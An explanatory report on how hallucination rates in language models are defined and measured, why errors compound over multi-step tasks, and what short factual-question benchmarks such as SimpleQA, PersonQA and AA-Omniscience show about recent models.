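# Hallucination rates and task complexity: short factual questions, multi-step reasoning and what they mean for verification

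## What counts as a hallucination, and what counts as a complex task

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one word or word fragment at a time, choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A hallucination is content that the model presents as sound but that is false or unsupported by the source the task names. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a typical example. The company's researchers, who included Adam Kalai, asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong.

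Models have improved on short questions of this kind, but many people suspect that the errors have moved into long answers and multi-step work, where readers have more trouble seeing them. Testing this requires clear definitions, because "hallucination", "hallucination rate" and "complex task" each have several meanings in the literature, and switching between meanings can make an improvement look like a decline.

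A reasoning model is one that its developer has trained or set to produce intermediate steps before its answer. The text of those steps is the reasoning trace. Some providers show users the whole trace, while others show a summary or nothing. Abstention means declining to answer or saying "I don't know".

### False, unsupported, or both

The definition of hallucination combines two checks. Factuality is whether a claim is true of the world, and source faithfulness is whether the document that the model received or cites supports the claim. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, gives an example of an answer that is factual but unfaithful. A document wrongly gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998, which is correct. That answer is an error for someone who wants to know what the document contains, but not for someone who wants to know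 when Google was founded.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that evaluators can label an answer a hallucination only after they decide what counts as the truth for the task, how much of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two sources conflict.

Researchers disagree about what "hallucination" should cover. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats it as the opposite of faithfulness to a source, which suits systems that summarise or translate a given text. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to models that answer from what they learned in training. It defines a hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's input or its training data, and treats factuality as a separate problem. In one of its examples, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked in December 2024 which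 city hosted the latest Summer Olympics, and it answers Tokyo. The answer is false, because Paris hosted the Games in summer 2024, but *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data.

Their distinction is useful to developers because the remedies differ. Fresh documents can correct an outdated answer, while a model that describes a non-existent bookstore in Hong Kong (another of their examples) needs to learn to abstain. The distinction matters less to a person deciding whether to rely on an answer. It is also hard to apply, because few people can search a commercial model's training data, and even Bang and colleagues have to assume that Wikipedia is in it. The broader definition, false or unsupported, is more practical for comparing studies.

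Even under the broad definition, a missing source means different things in different tasks, as Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and company reports. If the task requires support from a supplied document, a claim without that support counts as a hallucination. In an open search, failure to find a source doesn't make the claim false, only unknown. They also distinguish hallucination from deception, because a false statement alone is not evidence of intent.

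### How to count wrong answers

A short factual question has three possible outcomes. The model answers correctly, answers wrongly, or abstains. Three measures follow:

- accuracy = right answers ÷ all questions
- wrong-answer rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions
- conditional hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all responses that were not correct, abstentions included

The wrong-answer rate and the conditional hallucination rate can move in opposite directions. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 10. Its wrong-answer rate is 30%. Its conditional hallucination rate, which leaves out the questions it got right, is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%. A better-informed model gets 90 right, gets 9 wrong and declines 1. Its wrong-answer rate is only 9%, but its conditional rate is 9 ÷ 10, or 90%. The second model looks worse on the conditional measure even though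 it gives fewer than a third as many false answers.

Real models show the same pattern. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 expert-level factual questions, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It reported 39% accuracy and an 81% conditional rate for OpenAI's GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, a setting that allows a lot of computation for intermediate steps. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (Artificial Analysis, April 2026) reported 57% accuracy and an 86% conditional rate for GPT-5.5 at its highest setting. The wrong-answer rate, which is the conditional rate multiplied by the share of questions not answered correctly, fell from about 49% to about 37%.

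| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Invented model B | 90 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 99% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 33% |

The last two rows show OpenAI's results for o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA, another set of short questions. GPT-5-thinking-mini was slightly less accurate than o4-mini but made about a third as many errors, because it abstained on half the questions.

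The phrase "hallucination rate" is used for both measures. OpenAI divides wrong answers by all questions, while Artificial Analysis divides them by the questions not answered correctly, so o4-mini's hallucination rate is 75% by OpenAI's formula and 99% by Artificial Analysis's. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, confuses the two. It defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These cannot both be shares of all answers, because they add up to more than 100%. The model's wrong-answer rate was about 40%.

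The wrong-answer rate is better for estimating how many false answers to expect from a batch of similar questions, and the conditional rate is better for measuring how often a model answers when it would have done better to abstain. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%) and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest conditional rate (4%). These scores are not comparable with the earlier ones because the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores (right answers minus wrong ones).

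People who run a system that can withhold answers often also use coverage, the share of requests the system answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. In an illustration by Yu and colleagues, a system that answers 6,000 of 10,000 requests and gets 30 of them wrong has a coverage of 60% and a selective risk of 0.5%. Reporting only the selective risk would make a system that refuses nearly everything look better than it is.

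### What makes a task complex

A task can be complex in at least five ways, and it can have any one of them without the others.

Some tasks are hard only because the fact is rare. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts birthdays that appear once or never in the training data with country capitals, which appear often. Questions about the two are equally short, but models seldom get capitals wrong. They tend to guess at birthdays because training and testing reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Similarly, one question in AA-Omniscience asks for the higher heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. The answer is 24.8, and a model that hasn't memorized it has little to reason from. Low scores on such questions are evidence about recall of obscure facts, not about performance on long tasks.

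An answer can contain many claims even when each one is simple. A claim is one checkable statement, and a request for a biography may produce forty of them. If two of the forty are false, 5% of the claims are wrong, but a grader who marks whole answers records a failure. For this reason, Yu and colleagues warn against directly comparing error rates from long and short answers.

The claims in a biography are mostly independent of each other, so a wrong birthplace does not make the date of death wrong. But in a calculation, a proof or a computer program, each step uses the results of earlier steps, so the number of dependent steps matters even when every fact involved is common knowledge.

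Long conversations make a task harder because the model has to keep track of what the user said many messages ago, and its own earlier mistakes remain in the text it continues from. Working with many documents or tools (search engines, databases, programs that the model can run) also adds difficulty, because the model has to find the right source and then report its contents accurately. It can also call a tool that does not exist, which Yu and colleagues list among the errors that researchers have observed.

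There is some direct evidence that a model can handle one of these difficulties well and still struggle with another. *HalluWorld* (2026) describes a benchmark of artificial environments whose true state the researchers know completely, so they can check every answer about what a model has seen there. The researchers tested a dozen leading and open models. The leading ones got close to perfect scores on questions about directly observed facts but still made errors when they had to remember earlier observations or work out the consequences of an event, a difference that a single scale from "simple" to "complex" would hide.

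### Premises, inferences and propagation

A wrong result at the end of a multi-step task can have different causes. Yu and colleagues distinguish unsupported premises, invalid inferences and error propagation, using the example of a calculation based on a number from a search. If nothing supports the number, the premise is at fault, and the fix is to check the source. If the number is right but the arithmetic is wrong, the inference is at fault, and rechecking the source would not help. Either error propagates if later steps rely on it, but not if the model writes it down and then discards it.

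Their worked example is a trace for the problem of finding the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. The quick method first replaces each factor with its remainder. Since 33 × 31 = 1023, the four factors leave 1, 24, 27 and 30. Then 24 × 27 = 648, which leaves 21, and 21 × 30 = 630, which leaves 3, the correct answer.

The trace gives the remainder of 1024 as 29 instead of 1. This is an invalid inference from true premises, since the problem supplies the number 1024. Three more wrong remainders follow, and the later products that use them lead to a final answer of 27. That answer is consistent with the steps before it, so a reader who checks only whether the conclusion follows from the trace will find nothing wrong. Redoing the calculation without the trace will show that the answer is wrong, but not where the error began. Changing the final 27 to 3 would correct the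 answer but leave the faulty steps in place.

A second trace in the survey went wrong without an earlier error propagating. The problem asked which pairs of three statements suffice to determine a number. The model correctly showed that the first statement gives 43 when combined with either of the others. It then accepted the remaining pair as sufficient too, although both of those statements establish only that the digits differ by one. No later step used this mistake, but the model then chose an answer option that contradicted its own valid results.

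Both traces come from the dataset in *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which was built with four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All four are far behind the best models of late 2026, so the cases illustrate types of error but don't show how often current models make them. A correct answer also doesn't guarantee that the trace reflects how the model reached it. Annotators judged that the trace did not do so for 185 of the 790 correct answers, or 23%. This kind of faithfulness, to the model's own process, is separate from faithfulness to a source. The 23% is a rough figure because the annotators could not observe that process and had to infer it from visible signs such as skipped steps.

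Sorting errors by origin is also somewhat uncertain. Two members of Yu's laboratory separately labelled 48 traces and agreed on the location of the first error in 41 of them.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

The suspicion that hallucinations have moved into complex work contains three claims:

1. Errors on simple recall have fallen over time.
2. A given model errs more as a task grows longer.
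3. Newer or reasoning-trained models err more on complex tasks than their predecessors did.

People often confuse three things: how error rates change between models, how they differ between short and long tasks, and how often a particular user sees errors. Suppose a 2024 model gets 10% of one-step tasks and 50% of ten-step tasks wrong, and its 2026 successor gets 1% and 10% wrong. The newer model is far better at both kinds of task. Both models still err more on longer tasks, and the ratio between the two error rates has risen from five to ten. A user who gave the older model one-step tasks and then moved on to ten-step tasks with the newer one would see errors in 10% of answers in both years, and may well conclude that nothing has changed.

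Progress on recall implies little about long tasks. GPT-5-thinking-mini made fewer errors than o4-mini on SimpleQA because it abstained more, which doesn't show how often either model makes mistakes partway through a derivation. Claims about recall also need to specify the measure, since GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5 on the wrong-answer rate but worse on the conditional rate.

The claim that newer models do worse on complex tasks is the hardest to test because it requires comparing models on the same complex tasks with the same grading. Attributing the difference to reasoning training requires two models that differ only in that training, but released models usually also differ in their training data, rewards and willingness to answer. Yu and colleagues found no study among 58 sources isolating a change that improves reasoning but makes factual claims less reliable. Answer length also complicates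 the comparison. If the older model makes twenty claims and gets two wrong, and the newer one makes sixty and gets three wrong, the newer model has made more false statements but has half the error rate.

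## What theory predicts about rare facts, guessing and long chains of steps

Learning theory explains why a model trained on text makes factual errors, and why later training often fails to stop them. Elementary probability explains why a small chance of error at each step becomes a large one over many steps. Both arguments rest on assumptions that real systems often break, which changes the predictions.

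### Why correct training text still produces errors

Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses a large body of text to produce a base model, which can continue a text but hasn't yet learned to act as an assistant. The later stages are called post-training. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-fitted base model will produce certain kinds of false statement even if every sentence in its training text is true.

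Their proof links writing valid text to the easier task of judging whether a given text is valid. Take a set of plausible texts, some valid and the rest errors. Half the items in the judging test are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. A text counts as "judged valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem is:

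error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the texts above the cut-off.

A model can fail the judging test in two ways, and both lead to errors in writing. It may give a false text a probability above the cut-off of 1/|E|. That text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model writes it at least twice as often as it appears in the test. Or the model may give valid texts too little probability. If the training distribution puts 30% of its probability on texts below the cut-off, a calibrated model also puts about 30% there. Valid texts can account for very little of that 30%, since each receives at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of it goes to errors.

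For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has 364 wrong dates. Pretraining also tends to keep δ small, because if the model gave too much or too little probability to the texts above the cut-off, scaling all those probabilities up or down would improve its training score. When no pattern separates true statements from false ones, the model can judge them no better than chance, and its error rate in writing approaches 100%.

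The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. OpenAI's 2025 preprint of the work describes a system that never hallucinates because it answers only what it can from a question database and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". The theorem allows this because the system would predict ordinary text very poorly, which makes δ large. Santosh Vempala, a co-author at Georgia Tech, said in a talk on the OpenAI paper that post-training could in principle bring hallucination down to zero. OpenAI still expects that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions have no available answer.

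Missing facts are only one source of error. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Intermediate steps can fix this kind of error but can't supply a birthday missing from the training text.

### Facts that appear only once

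The theory makes its most specific prediction about arbitrary facts, which cannot be worked out from other facts. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, by Kalai and Vempala, gave an early version of this prediction, and the later work adds questions and abstentions.

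The errors fall on facts that never appear, and the share of facts that appear once estimates how common those are. The model could memorize the facts that appear once, so it need not get them wrong. The estimation method goes back to Alan Turing. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the catch, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%.

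The full bound has correction terms. With *s* for the share of the *N* training examples whose question has an answer only once in the data, it holds with at least 99% probability that:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

For birthdays, the second term is about half a percentage point. The third is about 12 points with a million examples and half a point with a billion. If the share is 20%, a perfectly calibrated model must therefore have an error rate of at least about 8% with a million examples and 19% with a billion. In the proof's supplement, Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated algorithm that memorizes every answer it has seen and either abstains or guesses at random on the rest. Its error rate is close to *s*, so no proof could raise the lower bound by much.

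The bound is only a minimum, and models can make more errors than it predicts. Most books and papers appear many times in training text, so the bound for references should be low, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than a database would. The bound also assumes that people ask about facts in the same proportions as the training text covers them, so someone who mostly asks about obscure people will see more errors.

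Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often facts appeared in training. They first used 10,000 film records (actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year) to train bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. As the share of facts appearing once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to 50%. It stayed below that share because miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, also rose.

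They then trained four small language models on invented biographies. In one of them, T5-small, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. The repetition made the model overconfident about a few facts, which it then produced more often in place of doubtful ones. Accuracy on direct questions stayed near its earlier level, although it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition. The same method increased hallucination in two GPT-2 models.

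These results support the general relationship but not a fixed formula. Miao and Kearns found that the size of each effect varied with the model and the data, and their models are tiny by current standards. The test is also not fully independent, because the journal lists the paper's reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which match the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala.

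### Grading that rewards guesses

Post-training could teach a model to abstain on the facts it lacks, but most benchmarks don't reward abstaining. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so guessing scores higher than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, might score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

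A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L*. A model that is right with probability *p* can expect *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* from answering. This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, set *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t* and solve for *L*:

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

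For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2, which the *Nature* paper corrects.) When a model is 80% sure, answering has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. When it is 60% sure, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. A threshold of 0.9 requires a penalty of 9. The net score that Artificial Analysis uses, right answers minus wrong ones, has a penalty of 1, so it favors answering whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong.

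Kalai and colleagues want each benchmark question to state the penalty for a wrong answer, a format they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when there is no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high.

A test of the idea used the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA and four models from 2025. With a simple safeguard, each model answered twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, the system returned the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table gives the results when the question did not mention scoring. The wrong-answer rates are calculated by subtracting the published net score from the published accuracy.

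| Model | Right, no safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but every model's accuracy fell, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With an open rubric, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's net score rose from 0.18 to 0.30. At a penalty of 0, the models were instructed never to abstain, so the researchers changed the safeguard to choose the better of the two answers, and accuracy rose by one or two points.

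Stating the rule also helped without the safeguard. Grok 4's net score at a penalty of 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

o4-mini was slightly more accurate than the more cautious GPT-5-mini, but this lead disappeared under an open rubric that told both models to make their best guess. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, while o4-mini's stayed between 20% and 21%. GPT-5-mini could therefore answer slightly more of the questions correctly, although its caution had lowered its earlier score.

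This is good evidence that the scoring rule affects which system wins a comparison. It is weaker evidence that accuracy leaderboards caused models to guess, because showing that would require training otherwise identical models on different rewards. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use. They sort responses into right, wrong and abstaining, which leaves out hedged answers and treats small and large errors alike.

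Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected on commercial grounds in The Conversation in September 2025, arguing that users might abandon a chatbot that declined 30% of their questions and that estimating confidence takes extra computation. The safeguard in the experiment does require two answers and a comparison, while a plain reply requires only one answer. The objection concerns whether companies will adopt the remedy and doesn't dispute the mathematics.

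### How small errors compound

In Kalai and colleagues' theory, a whole biography can count as an error if it contains one false claim, so longer answers are more likely to fail. If each claim or step is right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the chance that all *n* are right is *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is about 37%, and at 99.9% it is about 90%.

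The same arithmetic applies to long answers. If each of fifty claims has a 2% chance of being false, the chance of at least one false claim is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, although the average number of false claims per answer is only one.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a well-known version of this argument in talks in 2023. He applied the formula to tokens (words or word fragments). If each token has a fixed chance of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with the answer's length. LeCun concluded that this was a flaw in the design that developers could not easily fix.

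In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues made a related argument and tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimization problem. Accuracy fell sharply as the problems grew, and GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, the chance of error approaches 100% exponentially as a problem gets larger. Their experiments predate reasoning models and are now mainly of historical interest, but the formula still appears in arguments about long tasks.

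### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that every step is equally risky. Unequal risks do not improve the chance of success if the average risk stays the same. Five steps with a 20% error rate each and 95 perfect ones give a 33% chance of success, slightly worse than 100 steps at 1%. But if a task grows only by adding easy steps, its chance of success barely falls.

This is a serious problem for the version about tokens, because many tokens merely complete a word or a familiar phrase. Mikhail Arbuzov, Alexey Shvets and Sisong Bei argued in *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) that errors concentrate in the 5–10% of tokens where the text makes an important choice. If every token in a 1,000-token answer carries a 1% risk of error, the chance of an answer with no errors is about 0.004%. If only 50 tokens carry that risk, the chance is about 61%.

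The assumption that errors are independent matters even more. Suppose a model has 99.9% reliability per step on half its tasks and 98.1% on the other half, perhaps because the two halves cover different subjects. Its average is 99%, but it completes 53% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if every step had 99% reliability. At 500 steps, the figures are about 30% and 0.7%. When errors cluster in certain tasks, more of the other tasks finish without one, so a single average can make long tasks look nearly impossible when many of them are not.

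Errors can also cluster within a task, because a model continues from text that contains its earlier mistakes. If one mistake is enough to fail the task, later mistakes do not change the pass rate, but they add to the false claims a reader has to find and affect the chance of recovery. Reliability may also fall as the text gets longer, even before the first mistake. Success would then decline faster than the formula predicts.

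The formula also assumes that errors are never corrected. If the system catches and fixes 80% of errors before they affect anything else, a 1% error rate becomes 0.2%, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to about 82%. But if checking also introduces errors into 0.2% of the correct steps, success falls back to about 67%. Yu and colleagues add that accepting a correction to one step does not show that the final result has been fixed, since later work may still depend on the old version. Similarly, when an agent (a system that carries out tasks using tools) stores a false claim in memory, the harm depends on whether anything reuses the claim before someone corrects it.

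A model's check on its own work may miss the errors it is most likely to make. In the SimpleQA experiment, asking GPT-5 each question twice removed about two-thirds of its wrong answers. The rest remained because the model judged its two answers consistent. The two-thirds figure can't be applied to steps in a long task, because it comes from short questions and the check withheld answers instead of correcting them.

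Finally, not every step has to be right. A mathematician can abandon a failed approach without harming the final proof, and so can a model. Making several attempts also helps if there is a way to identify a successful one. If one attempt succeeds 37% of the time, five independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. A program's tests or a proof checker may be able to identify it, but there may be no equally reliable way to choose among attempts at a historical essay.

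| Reliability per step | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99%, with 80% of errors fixed | 99.8% | 98% | 82% | 14% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

### A constant chance of failure

It is hard to count the steps in a real task. The philosopher Toby Ord avoided the problem by measuring length in time. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Ord used results from METR, an organization that tests AI systems on software and research tasks and records how long skilled people need for them. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard: the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, given that it hasn't failed yet. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and

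chance of success = 2^(−task length ÷ half-life)

An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on 25% of two-hour tasks and 0.4% of eight-hour tasks. It reaches 90% success only on tasks of about nine minutes, and 99% only on tasks of under a minute.

Ord found that this simple curve fitted the METR results well, and suggested that longer tasks contain more subtasks, where failing any one can make the whole task fail. Ord cautioned that the pattern might not hold for other sets of tasks. In the same data, human success rates fell more slowly as tasks got longer, possibly because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes.

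A good fit does not show that the hazard is constant for each task. If some tasks are much easier for an agent than others, the long tasks it has not yet failed after several hours will tend to be the easy ones, so the average hazard will fall with time. METR's own method allows for a slower decline because it fits a logistic curve, which has an extra parameter for how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. If the odds of success halve whenever task length doubles, an agent with a 50% chance at one hour has an 11% chance at eight hours, about 28 times Ord's figure. The two curves agree at the half-life, so results near that length are weak evidence about very long tasks.

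### Predictions for recall, length and newer models

In theory, errors on simple recall can fall over time, but this is not guaranteed. More training text fills some gaps but also introduces new rare facts, so the share of facts that appear only once may not shrink. A model should give fewer wrong answers when it learns more, searches for what it doesn't know, or abstains. If developers reward accuracy alone, models should learn more but keep guessing when they don't know the answer. This matches the change from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, where the wrong-answer rate fell but the conditional hallucination rate rose.

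The prediction that a given model errs more on longer tasks is much firmer. It holds whenever the extra length adds steps that can fail, that affect the result, and that nothing reliably corrects. How quickly success declines has to be measured, for example with tests of long-task execution.

Because errors compound, small gains in per-step reliability help most on complex tasks, and compounding gives no reason to expect newer models to do worse on them. Raising per-step reliability from 99% to 99.9% increases the success rate by 0.9 percentage points on a single step and by 54 points over 100 steps. It also lengthens the task that a model completes half the time from 69 steps to 693. Both failure rates fall, but the 100-step rate goes from 63 times the one-step rate to 95 times.

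A newer model could still do worse if its training made individual steps less reliable or made it less likely to correct mistakes, or if it takes more steps. A reasoning model that takes 1,000 steps on a problem its predecessor handled in 100 needs about a tenth of the error rate per step to match its predecessor's accuracy, unless the extra steps include checks that catch mistakes.

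## Benchmarks of short factual questions

Benchmarks of short factual questions give the most direct evidence on whether errors in simple recall have fallen over time. Each question has one brief answer, so grading is quick and mostly uncontroversial. But benchmark builders usually keep the questions that models often get wrong, so a model that gets 40% of them wrong will do much better on the questions people ordinarily ask. The scores are useful for comparing models on the same questions, but they are a poor estimate of how many false answers a chatbot's users receive.

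### SimpleQA, SimpleQA Verified and FACTS

Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published SimpleQA in 2024, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Its questions range from science to television, and each has a single answer that should not change over time. The researchers accepted most of the questions only after GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 had answered them incorrectly. A second person answered each question independently, and the researchers kept only those on which the two people agreed. They estimated that about 3% of the remaining questions were faulty. A judge model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

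In the first tests, GPT-4o got 38% of the questions right and 61% wrong. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview got 43% right and 48% wrong. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 got 63% right and 37% wrong. GPT-4.5 had no reasoning training, and OpenAI described it as its largest model so far. Accuracy has not risen with every release since. GPT-5 got 49% right in the tests by Kalai and colleagues, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 71%.

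Size is a likely reason for GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-5. Jackson and colleagues found that, among models whose size is public, larger ones answer more factual questions correctly, but did not find that they are consistently better at abstaining.

Lukas Haas and colleagues at Google found repeated questions, an uneven choice of topics and some wrong reference answers in SimpleQA. Their *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a cleaned set of 1,000 questions with the same three outcomes. In November 2025, Google reported accuracy on this set of 72% for its newly released Gemini 3 Pro, 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 35% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy figures like these are evidence of how much a model knows, not how often it hallucinates.

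Google's FACTS Benchmark Suite, from December 2025, has four parts. One of them, Parametric, tests how well a model recalls facts stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It has 2,104 trivia questions with answers on Wikipedia, such as who played harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*, and Google keeps half of them private. Gemini 3 Pro answered 76% correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 63% and GPT-5 56%. The share of questions that Gemini 3 Pro did not answer correctly was about a third lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

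### PersonQA and the rise of 2025

To argue that newer models hallucinate more, people most often cite a result from PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about people, based on public facts. OpenAI's April 2025 system card (a report on a model's safety and limitations) for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini gave hallucination rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for the older o1.

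The same card also gave each model's accuracy. If accuracy and the hallucination rate are both shares of all questions, as in OpenAI's SimpleQA tables, subtracting them from 100% gives the share of questions the model did not attempt.

| PersonQA, April 2025 | Right | Wrong | Neither | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |
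| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% |

o3 attempted 29 more questions per hundred than o1. It gained 12 right answers and 17 wrong ones. OpenAI gave a similar explanation, that o3 makes more claims overall and so makes more correct and more incorrect ones. o4-mini is a smaller model and knew less than o1, but it also abstained less. The increase in false answers was real, and anyone who relied on o3 for facts about people had reason to care about it. It does not show that reasoning training damaged recall, because o3 recalled more than o1 did.

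A model's PersonQA scores also vary between reports. OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 20% for o1 in its GPT-4.5 card and 16% two months later. o4-mini's rate fell from 48% to 36% in the August 2025 card for the gpt-oss models, although its accuracy stayed at 36%. The two gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, had rates of 49% and 53%. They are much smaller than OpenAI's leading models of the time, so their scores are weak evidence of whether the leading models were improving. In the GPT-5 card, published the same month, GPT-5-thinking and o3 had nearly the same accuracy on SimpleQA (55% and 54%), but GPT-5-thinking got 40% of the questions wrong and o3 got 46%.

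### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience has the longest recent series of results, and it reports abstention separately from knowledge. The original version, by Jackson and colleagues, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from textbooks, official documentation and similar sources, then revised or discarded the unsatisfactory ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has several possible answers, so the system narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the answer is a detail of one web page rather than knowledge of the subject. The researchers also tested the questions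 on models from many companies to make sure the final set was difficult.

The models have no search engine or other tools. Their instructions are to give only the answer, and to say so if they do not know it, because that is better than a wrong answer. Most models still guess when they do not know the answer.

A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorts the responses into correct, partly correct, incorrect and not attempted. For the question about coal coke, where the right answer is 24.8, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If a model responds that it does not know and then suggests two possible names, the response counts as not attempted, even when one of the names is right. The grading instructions are not entirely consistent about numbers. An answer of 100.2 million counts as correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but 28.1 million counts as only partly correct when the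 reference answer is 28 million. Grading such close answers as partly correct can slightly lower a model's accuracy without adding to its incorrect answers.

The main score, originally called the Omniscience Index, is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones per 100 questions. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that always abstains scores 0. In November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested (Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4) scored above zero, so a model that always abstained would have ranked fourth.

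| Original version, November 2025 | Accuracy | Conditional hallucination rate | Wrong-answer rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |

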